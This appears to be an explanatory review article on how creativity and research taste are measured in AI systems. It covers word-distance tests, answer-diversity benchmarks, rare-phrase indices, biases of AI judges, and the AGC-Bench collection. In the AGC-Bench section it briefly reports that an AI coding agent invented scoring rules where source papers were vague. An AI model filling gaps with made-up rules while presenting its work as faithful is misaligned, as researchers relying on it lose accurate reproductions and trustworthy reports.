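# Evaluating creativity and intuition in AI systems

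## Creativity, intuition and the difficulty of testing them

Evaluating creativity and intuition in AI systems means measuring how well they do work that has no single right answer, such as proposing an original idea or judging which of two research projects deserves a year's effort. Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Traditionally, the makers of a benchmark knew the correct answer to every question in it. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large bodies of text and can now answer questions, write code and operate computers, score near the top of many such benchmarks, and evaluators have turned to less clearly defined abilities. Psychologists have been trying to define and test those abilities in people for decades, and defining them is the first difficulty.

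### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. This view is so widely accepted that they call it the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023). Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who traced its history in a 2012 paper, named the two parts originality and effectiveness. Originality alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be original. Writers describe effectiveness in many ways (useful, worthwhile, appropriate to the task), but the most workable phrasing for testing AI is "fitting for its purpose", because it lets an evaluator score a clever fraud as creative without calling it good.

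The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), separates psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus would count as psychologically creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare wrote it first. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had been coaxing her towards figures of speech and had perhaps mentioned a key idea or two.

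Both parts of that story apply to language models, though somewhat awkwardly. A model has almost certainly processed *Macbeth* in training. So "new to its maker" has to mean something like "absent from the training data and not hinted at in the prompt", and outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Newness to the world is a clearer concept, but confirming it requires searching everything anyone has published.

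Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a creative idea. People combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. They explore what an existing style or theory allows. Occasionally they change its rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Lobachevsky and others, for example, reached non-Euclidean geometry by dropping one of Euclid's axioms. Rule-changing ideas are probably the hardest to score, because judges learned the old rules. Boden remarks that the shock of such work can keep even fellow artists from seeing value in it.

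Value is generally harder to judge than newness. Philosophers of science have long tried, and in Boden's view failed, to define precisely what "simplicity" or "elegance" means in a theory, and whether a finding is interesting depends on which other theories exist at the time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, judgments of both novelty and effectiveness vary with the period, the culture and the evaluator's background.

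Some philosophers would object that only an agent can create anything, so a machine's output is no more creative than a snowflake. Boden does not try to settle this, but points out that even if one grants the objection, one can still ask whether a computer can produce ideas that at least appear creative. Tests of AI address this second question by scoring what the system produces.

### What counts as intuition, and when it deserves trust

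Intuition has a simpler definition than creativity. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players and helped found AI research, wrote in 1992 that a situation provides a cue, the cue gives an expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", he wrote. A chess master who sees a promising move at once is drawing on perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns. By this definition, it is reasonable to ascribe intuition to a language model, since training a model consists of extracting patterns from examples. A model that names the better of two projects without working through any steps is using recognition in Simon's sense.

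*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when intuitive recognition can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people with good intuitions, such as fire commanders. Somewhat to their surprise, they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

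Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers then questioned them about specific incidents and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who pick individual stocks do not meet the conditions, because if public information could predict a share's future value, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people feel just as sure of an intuition that comes from a crude rule of thumb as of one that comes from skill, so confidence does not help distinguish the two.

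Research often lacks both stable cues and good feedback. The cues are unstable because what makes a question worth asking changes as the field changes. Feedback is the bigger problem. The AI researcher Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that it often takes months to learn whether a research idea is good, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their taste, meaning their skill at judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. By contrast, estimates suggest that chess masters develop their skill through as much as 10,000 hours of practice, nearly all of it with quick results. Researchers also typically never see how the ideas they dropped would have turned out.

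A subtler problem may be that experience can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where this happens. They give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected the people he suspected. A senior scientist whose favourite idea attracts the best students and most of the money is in a similar but milder position, because that support can itself help the idea succeed.

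This explanation is incomplete, because some scientists clearly do have expert judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professions with real expertise, and court judges and stockbrokers among those without. They describe mixed cases as "fractionated expertise", in which the same professional is skilled at one task and unskilled at a neighbouring one. A mathematician learns within the hour whether a step in a proof works, but may wait a decade to learn whether the whole research programme was worth the effort. One would therefore expect mathematicians to have good intuition about proof steps and much less reliable intuition about research programmes.

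The weakness of human intuition makes expert opinion a doubtful standard for testing AI, but it also leaves room for AI to do better than the experts. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong too, but they detected weak regularities and applied them consistently. A model trained on the outcomes of a million research papers might do something similar, even where no individual could have learned the pattern.

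### Turning an ability into a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a language model has research taste. Taste is what psychologists call a construct, an ability that can't be observed directly and has to be tested through something that can. Operationalising it means turning it into a concrete task and a scoring rule. The evaluator might collect 400 pairs of research ideas, ask the model which idea in each pair is better, and report the percentage it gets right. Blind guessing would score about 50%. The TASTE benchmark poses choices of broadly this kind.

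The ground truth is the answer or outcome against which the evaluator scores a response. Here it might be a panel's verdict on a pair of ideas, or the results when somebody carries out both. These are different tests, even if the pairs and the prompt are identical, because a panel can prefer an idea that then fails.

If the ground truth comes from people, an evaluation depends heavily on how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same item. Suppose one idea in each pair is better, and each expert identifies it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 70% of pairs, p is about 0.82. A model that always picked the better idea would therefore score about 82% against one such expert, and a model that scored 95% would be reproducing that expert's mistakes. Individual experts are also inconsistent. In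 a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it lacked the clinician's inconsistency.

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of taste. If the better idea in each pair tends to have the longer description, a model can do well by picking the longer text. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns also identifies a problem that matters for constructs like taste. Larger models do better on almost everything, so when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract separate abilities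 from a table of benchmark scores, the "abilities" often turn out to be proxies for model size. A taste score that rises with each new generation of models may likewise be tracking general capability. Evaluators therefore want specificity, which is how well the test predicts taste beyond what general capability predicts.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a test's answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. If the 400 pairs come from published work, the model may have read which idea succeeded, in which case the test measures memory. Contamination is a further problem for tests of creativity because a remembered idea isn't new to the model, and so doesn't meet the definition of creativity.

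The last factor is saturation, when the leading systems all score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. Saturation did more than anything else to push evaluators towards open-ended skills.

### Why evaluators moved to open-ended skills

The most systematic evidence on saturation comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they took the five best models and compared the gap between the best and the fifth with the gap that chance alone might produce. With s₁ and s₅ as the two scores, their index is

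S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the number of test items grows. An index near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test of n items had only √n. If the best model scored 90% on the 400 pairs of research ideas and the fifth-best scored 85%, their formula would give an index of 0.79, and the test would count as saturated. Using all 400 pairs in the calculation would give an index of about 0.01. When they used the full number of items for the real benchmarks, the ranking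 from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count. The index can also be high whenever the top models' scores are close together, even if all five score only 40% and none has solved the benchmark.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that benchmarks with open-ended formats last longer than multiple-choice ones. In their study, "open-ended" means that the model writes out its answer instead of selecting one, and a written answer can still have exactly one correct value, so the finding does not necessarily undercut the move to testing open-ended skills. Private test sets did not help either, though the sample included only four. Expert-curated benchmarks did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

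ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI systems can reach the top of a test's scale. The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure generalisation instead of stored knowledge. In the third version, a system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and learn by acting in them, and its score reflects how efficiently it learns. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 99.9%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. (A human baseline is the score that people of a stated kind reach on the same task under stated conditions.) OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run to match ordinary use more closely, so the comparison between models isn't exact, but this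 can't explain the nearly seventy-point gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5.

Not every test with fixed answers has gone this way. According to the same announcement, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. But makers of such tests now have to plan for them to be useful only briefly. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, designed a set of programming tasks to be very hard, but said that models had solved many of them before he released it.

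Adamczewski gives another reason to be dissatisfied with tests with fixed answers. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer graduate-level science questions that can't be solved by searching the web, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks people expected too much, because a high score shows only that a system can do tasks like those in the test, and the test's makers never claimed more. On either view, finding out whether AI can do research requires tests that are more like research.

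There is also a practical motive, because deciding what to do takes up a larger share of a project as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one to decide what to do and nine to write the code and run the experiments. If AI makes the work of those nine weeks nine times faster, the project takes two weeks, and deciding goes from a tenth of the time to half. Something like this is happening in software, where Burnham says engineers spend much more of their time delegating and managing than writing code. When he assembled a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, AI helped somewhat with the programs that check solutions, but the bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems, which the systems were not much good at. Some forecasters go further and treat better taste as a multiplier on the speed of AI research as a whole.

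### Scoring without an answer key

A test of creativity can have an answer key. The Remote Associates Test, from the 1960s, gives people three words and asks for a fourth that links them. For *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, the answer is *cheese*. Scoring is quick and leaves little room for dispute. But the key contains only links that the test's author had already found, so the most anyone can show is psychological creativity, and a person who finds a different, better link gets no marks.

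The same thing happens in tests that look far more practical. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, scores a model's code by running it against prepared checks. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI examined the tasks that models kept failing and found that many of the checks rejected working code because they were written with a particular solution in mind.

Without an answer key, an evaluator can give credit for unexpected answers but has no standard for deciding which of them are good. Boden saw this problem in programs that evolve pictures by making random changes to their own rules. It was relatively easy to get a program to transform its style, but hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for it to choose among the results, so a gallery visitor chose instead. Programs could run without this help when engineers could write down the criterion, as they could for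 one that located leaks in oil pipelines.

The central difficulty in testing creativity and taste is the lack of an answer key, and in the main attempts evaluators have used one of four substitutes for it.

One way to score creativity is by statistical distance. A program represents words or ideas as points in a space, based on how people use them in text, and measures how far a response is from the obvious ones. This method is cheap to run and gives the same result every time. It captures newness but is a poor measure of whether the response suits the task, so nonsense may score higher than any good idea.

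Another approach is judgement by people or by an AI judge, a language model that scores the output of other models. A judge can weigh fit as well as newness, but is subject to the disagreement and old habits already described. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judgement. Olah recommends asking a respected mentor to rate one's ideas from one to ten, as a quick proxy for months of work. In the same note, he records a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that most of his own research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in that but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving interviews. Burnham doubts that AI judges' verdicts on loosely defined qualities are worth much, and has more faith in human graders and in programs that check answers.

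Evaluators can also wait to see whether an experiment worked or whether other scientists built on a paper. This standard does not depend on the judge's opinion. However, the results come late and are often public by then, so the next model may have been trained on them. Attention from other scientists also depends on fashion and on who wrote the paper.

In mathematics and parts of computing, where answers can be proved, a program called a verifier can often check whether a solution is correct even if no one has seen the argument before. The evaluator therefore does not need to know the answer, and the model is not penalized for reaching it in an unusual way. However, this method limits the choice of questions. Burnham calls the requirements for his benchmark "somewhat unnatural", since each problem has to be unsolved, interesting to mathematicians and checkable by a program. A mathematician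 still has to judge beforehand, by taste, whether a problem is worth solving.

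## Scoring originality by the distance between words

The best-known test that scores originality by statistical distance is the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021. Test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, leaving out proper nouns and technical terms. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, people and OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions, and the people took about two minutes on average.

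### How the score works

To score a list, a program looks up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers that gives the word's position in space. Engineers compute these vectors from a very large body of text, in such a way that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The set that most scorers use, GloVe, has 300 numbers per word. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

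cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the vector. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the DAT score is the average distance over all pairs of words, times 100:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

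Scorers usually keep only the first seven valid words, so n is 7.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers: *cat* (4, 3), *dog* (3, 4) and *volcano* (4, −3). All three have length 5. The cosine of *cat* and *dog* is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. For *cat* and *volcano*, the cosine is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 and the distance is 0.72. For *dog* and *volcano*, the cosine is 0 and the distance is 1. The average distance is 0.587, which gives a score of 58.7. People typically score about 78 on the real test.

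*Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports that, in word-association data from people, the distance between words matched raters' judgements of novelty almost perfectly but their judgements of creativity only moderately.

### Three related tests

The Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) adds a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "rock", a good list might include *guitar*, *cliff* and *cradle*.

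*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) proposed the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE). The model writes chains of 20 words from a seed word, associating each word only with the one before it. A chain might begin *rock*, *stone*, *pebble*, *beach*, *sand*, *hourglass*, *time*. A program calculates each word's average distance from all the earlier words in its chain, then averages the results. Chains that move far from their starting point score highly. Qiu and Hu found that strong models matched people in general, but professionals consistently did better than the models.

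The Remote Associates Test tests convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that ties several things together, in this case three words. The DAT tests divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers.

### High scores without creativity

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) showed that a very simple program can outscore both people and language models on the DAT. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun least similar, on average, to those it already has. This greedy algorithm averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for 55 language models. The human figure uses GloVe alone, while the other two average over three sets of vectors, so the small gap between people and models means little. The difference in vectors can hardly explain the algorithm's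 lead, however.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared models' DAT lists with ten nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. They scored the lists with newer word vectors because GloVe can exaggerate the distances between rare words. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. Most families scored higher when told to maximise their DAT score than under the ordinary instructions. This second result is less damaging to the test, since a person who knew the scoring rule would presumably do better too, but it suggests that part of a model's score reflects familiarity with the test.

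Nakajima and colleagues designed CDAT to rule out random lists of words. A model's distance score counts only if its words are closer to the cue, on average, than random nouns are. This requirement also brings the test nearer to the standard definition of creativity.

The check only partly fixes the problem. Every model passed it at every temperature, so the ranking still depends on distance alone. Because the check applies to a model's average, a few irrelevant words can still raise its score. Smaller models mostly scored highest, but their words were also less relevant to the cue, so it isn't clear that they balanced distance and relevance better. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that size and further training make the larger models more conservative, though they say they have not shown this. The study compared the models with only 99 lists from 11 people.

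The evidence for these tests is thin even in people. Psychologists have checked the DAT mainly against the Alternative Uses Test, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object, and the two correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) But according to two reviews that Schapiro and colleagues cite, scores on the Alternative Uses Test correlate with people's own reports of creative achievement at only 0.17 to 0.22. Squaring those figures shows that the test accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in those reports. Perhaps nobody should expect more of a test this short, but a high DAT score is weak evidence that a person will go on to make anything creative. It is even weaker evidence for a model, which may have memorised a list of distant words.

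### Checking the tests against creative work

A better way to find out what the tests measure in models is to compare the models' scores with their work. Schapiro and colleagues gave the four tests to 55 models from ten developers, and used seven existing benchmarks as their standard of creative achievement. Three of the benchmarks cover creative writing. In Arena, users vote between two models' responses, while in EQ-Bench and Mazur, AI judges score stories. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. Kombine tests whether a model can combine unrelated concepts into new ones, and LiveIdeaBench has models propose research ideas from a single keyword.

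For each test and benchmark they calculated two numbers. Validity, in their narrow sense, is the plain correlation between test score and benchmark score. Specificity is what remains after removing general capability, for which they used accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. To compute it, one fits a straight line that predicts each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro accuracy, takes the part of the score that the line fails to predict, and correlates the test with that leftover part. Statisticians call the result a semi-partial correlation. It depends on just three ordinary correlations:

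specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

where v is the correlation between test and benchmark, a is the correlation between test and capability, and R is the correlation between benchmark and capability.

PACE shows how much controlling for general capability can matter. Its published correlation with Arena's writing scores is 0.74, but it also correlates with capability at 0.66, and Arena's writing scores correlate with capability at 0.87. If PACE were linked to writing only through capability, its expected correlation with the writing scores would be 0.66 × 0.87 = 0.574. The excess is 0.74 − 0.574 = 0.166. Dividing this by √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.493 gives a correlation of about 0.34 between PACE and the part of the writing scores that capability doesn't explain. PACE therefore accounts for 55% of the variation in writing scores overall, but about 11% of the variation that capability leaves unexplained.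 These numbers are illustrative, because the three correlations come from different samples of models and mix rank correlations with linear ones. When Schapiro and colleagues calculated everything from their own data, PACE had a validity of 0.71 on Arena and a specificity of 0.41.

The table gives their main results for writing and for variety of answers. Each cell shows validity, then specificity. A dagger marks values that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

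| Test | Arena writing | EQ-Bench writing | Mazur writing | Hivemind variety | NoveltyBench variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49† / 0.39† | 0.76† / 0.53† | 0.61† / 0.68† | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| CDAT | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| PACE | 0.71† / 0.41† | 0.71† / 0.30 | 0.76† / 0.52† | −0.05 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.17 |
| Remote Associates | 0.62† / 0.15 | 0.44† / 0.08 | 0.51† / 0.28 | −0.24 / −0.12 | −0.02 / −0.01 |

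The Remote Associates Test mostly tracks general capability. It correlates with all three writing benchmarks, but none of these correlations is clearly different from zero after controlling for capability. The DAT is the only test that remains significantly correlated with all three, which is somewhat surprising given how easy it is to game. The differences between models' scores were probably still somewhat informative because none of the models was deliberately running a greedy algorithm. That could change if developers started training models to do well on the test.

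CDAT, whose design follows the definition of creativity more closely, predicted none of the seven benchmarks. The relevance half of its score alone correlated with Arena's writing scores at 0.50, and at 0.33 after removing the effect of capability. On Kombine, the DAT, PACE and the Remote Associates Test all had high validity (0.58 to 0.70) but no significant specificity. For research ideas, only PACE had significant validity, but it had no significant specificity.

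Any test's specificity also has a limit. Schapiro and colleagues prove that a test that predicted a benchmark perfectly would have a specificity of √(1 − R²). For Arena, this limit is 0.49 because users' votes follow general capability so closely that little else is left to predict.

No test significantly predicted variety of answers. Only 25 to 27 models had scores on those two benchmarks, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant, and a weak link might have gone unnoticed. But the lists are consistent with this result. GPT-5.4, which had the highest DAT score, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and used only 98 different words out of a possible 400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Cohere's Command R+ came fourteenth on the DAT but used 351 different words.

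Some of this repetition seems to come from the training that turns a raw text-predicting model into an assistant. Schapiro and colleagues compared five raw models with their instruction-trained versions. The training raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B included "apple" in every list and used only 15 different words.

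### One original answer or many different ones

A list that starts with "quasar" may be original the first time, but not the fortieth. Schapiro and colleagues therefore distinguish point creativity, the ability to produce a single response that connects distant concepts, from distributional creativity, the ability to keep producing different responses. Only point creativity may matter to someone who wants one poem, but distributional creativity matters a great deal when a million people ask the same model for a business idea or a scientist samples a thousand hypotheses from it.

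Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot and chose 100 for close study. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers converted every answer into a vector and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average for a single model on a single question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model produced the same one, word for word.

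A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to different questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they offer this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They took pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because same-question pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

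Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, who had reported that models' metaphors about time form two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, alongside many rarer comparisons. These responses are still very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study has human answers to show whether people would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

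NoveltyBench does include human answers, though only a few. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, assembled 1,100 prompts that should produce varied replies, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models. Instead of averaging similarities, they sorted the answers into groups. Two answers belong to different groups if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names counts as a repeat. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs did the sorting, and agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The number of groups among k answers is the model's distinct score. A second score, utility, adds quality:

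utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ, for i from 1 to k

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × 10, or about 2.2 out of 10.

Several leading models of the time did little better than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers in ten and a utility score of 2.36, while GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and a utility score of 3.27. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university. Within a model family, the larger models often repeated themselves more.

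However, varied answers also have to be good. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers (6.74) but scored only 2.81 for utility, while Gemma 2 2B gave fewer (5.66) but had the highest utility of all, 4.63. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but GPT-5.4's quasars suggest that the problem persists.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, also group ten answers by meaning, but then calculate the entropy of the groups. Entropy is zero if every answer falls into one group and rises as the probability spreads over more groups. On practical puzzles, it matched people's judgements of which model had the broader range of ideas more closely than cosine similarity did (0.56 against 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Entropy did not rise steadily with a model's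 size or release date.

Simple changes to the prompt can increase variety. Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one helped. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the answers spread out considerably in vector space. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Much of the added spread may therefore have come from differences in wording.

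### Comparing phrases with existing text

A model's answers can differ from one another without any of them being new to the world. Researchers can test for newness more directly by searching a huge collection of existing writing for a text's phrases. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in its Creativity Index. For a given length L, the researchers calculate the share of a text's words that are not part of any phrase of L or more words found in the collection. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths.

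If a 20-word text has only one match of five or more words on the web, an eight-word phrase, then 12 of its 20 words are unmatched for lengths from five to eight, and the unmatched share is 0.6. For lengths of nine or more, the share is 1. A text made of longer borrowed phrases would have a lower share at more lengths, and so a lower index. Lu and colleagues can also count close paraphrases as matches, which catches borrowing that changes a few words.

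Using a collection of 900 million web documents, Lu and colleagues found that professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than early language models such as GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by 30.1%. Before scoring the human texts, the researchers removed every copy and quotation of them from the collection, because a text by Hemingway, for example, would otherwise have matched itself and scored zero.

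But a rare phrase may simply be bad. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers read human and AI text closely and made 8,618 annotations of how new it was and whether it made sense in context. Rarer expressions were more likely to count as creative, but about 91% of the rarest quarter did not. In text from open-source models, but not in human writing, rarer phrasing tended to fit its context less well.

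One remedy is to multiply novelty by quality, so that a text needs both to score well. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from this formula and measure novelty as the share of four-word sequences that do not appear in the Pile, a large text collection from 2020. A phrase that became a cliché after 2020 would count as new. Across 15 benchmarks and 26 models, they found that creativity benchmarks contain rarer prompts and answers than ordinary benchmarks. They also split a creative-writing benchmark into five parts by rarity and ranked the models by quality on each part. Rankings from the two rarest parts agreed better with Arena users' votes on creative writing (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.33) than those from the other three (0.06 to 0.15).

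Stronger models may cope better with unusual material of every kind, so the quality of their work on such material may not be a measure of creativity. Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they split up a set of difficult science questions, which nobody designed as a test of creativity. They accept that their results do not separate creativity from general capability. Unlike Schapiro and colleagues, they did not try to remove the effect of general capability.

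Their formula does show why making a model more random is a poor way to make it more creative. Doubling the temperature raised average novelty from 0.45 to 0.61 but cut average quality from 0.51 to 0.22. The product of the two averages, which is only a rough guide, fell from about 0.23 to 0.14.

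## Creative work judged by AI models and by professionals

Distances between words and counts of rare phrases are poor measures of a work's quality. Psychologists who study human creativity usually have experts judge it. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, a panel of experts (poets for poems, artists for collages) rates a set of works relative to each other. Each judge works alone and relies on their own sense of what is creative. The researchers check how well the ratings agree, then average them. According to *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, an article about the technique's weaknesses, some researchers consider it the closest thing the field has to a gold standard.

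Expert panels are slow and expensive, and a developer may want to compare dozens of models on thousands of prompts, so many evaluators use AI judges instead.

### The biases of AI judges

An AI judge receives the task, the response and usually some criteria, and returns a score or picks the better of two responses. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, summarise research showing that judges can favour a response for its position in the prompt or its length, and that they tend to score their own writing higher than other models' writing. Evaluators can reduce position bias by showing each pair twice, in opposite orders, and self-preference by using judges from several developers. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer story may be better developed.

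Judges also differ in how severely they score work of the same quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares AI judges' essay scores with human ones. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient AI judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 points below it. On another collection of essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by 1% of the scale or less, while the AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Correlation with human scores doesn't reveal this problem, since a judge that scored every essay exactly 189 points below the human reference would still correlate perfectly with it.

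### Building AGC-Bench

Hundreds of creativity benchmarks exist, each with its own prompts, scoring and choice of models, so their results are hard to combine. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, set out to run as many of them as possible on the same models. (The initials stand for "artificial general creativity".)

The researchers began with 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025. Language models screened the titles and abstracts and checked whether each paper's code or data was public, and graduate students reviewed what remained. The remaining papers contained 497 benchmarks. Some had little to do with creativity, and others needed more than text or images as input, which left 327 candidates. An AI coding agent rebuilt these as runnable tests, and people checked its work. The agent sometimes invented a scoring rule where a paper was vague, so the researchers made it cite a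 source for each rule. This produced 159 working tests, and 78 of them passed a final audit in time for the first release. Because the filters were mostly practical, the collection leans towards short written tasks that a program can score.

The published results come from 67 of the 78 datasets, which cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. In one problem-solving task, models have to say how to realign a jammed metal drawer using items such as a keyring, a shoebox and a pair of pyjamas. Another test is a version of the DAT. Beaty and colleagues ran 83 models on up to 50 items from each dataset and scored the responses using each benchmark's original method. They converted the results to standard deviations above or below the average model and averaged them across datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 came first at 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4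 and GPT-5.5 at 0.74.

Of the 78 tests in the release, 58 use formulas instead of AI judges. These formulas measure, for example, the percentage of exactly correct answers or the number of words a response shares with a reference text.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

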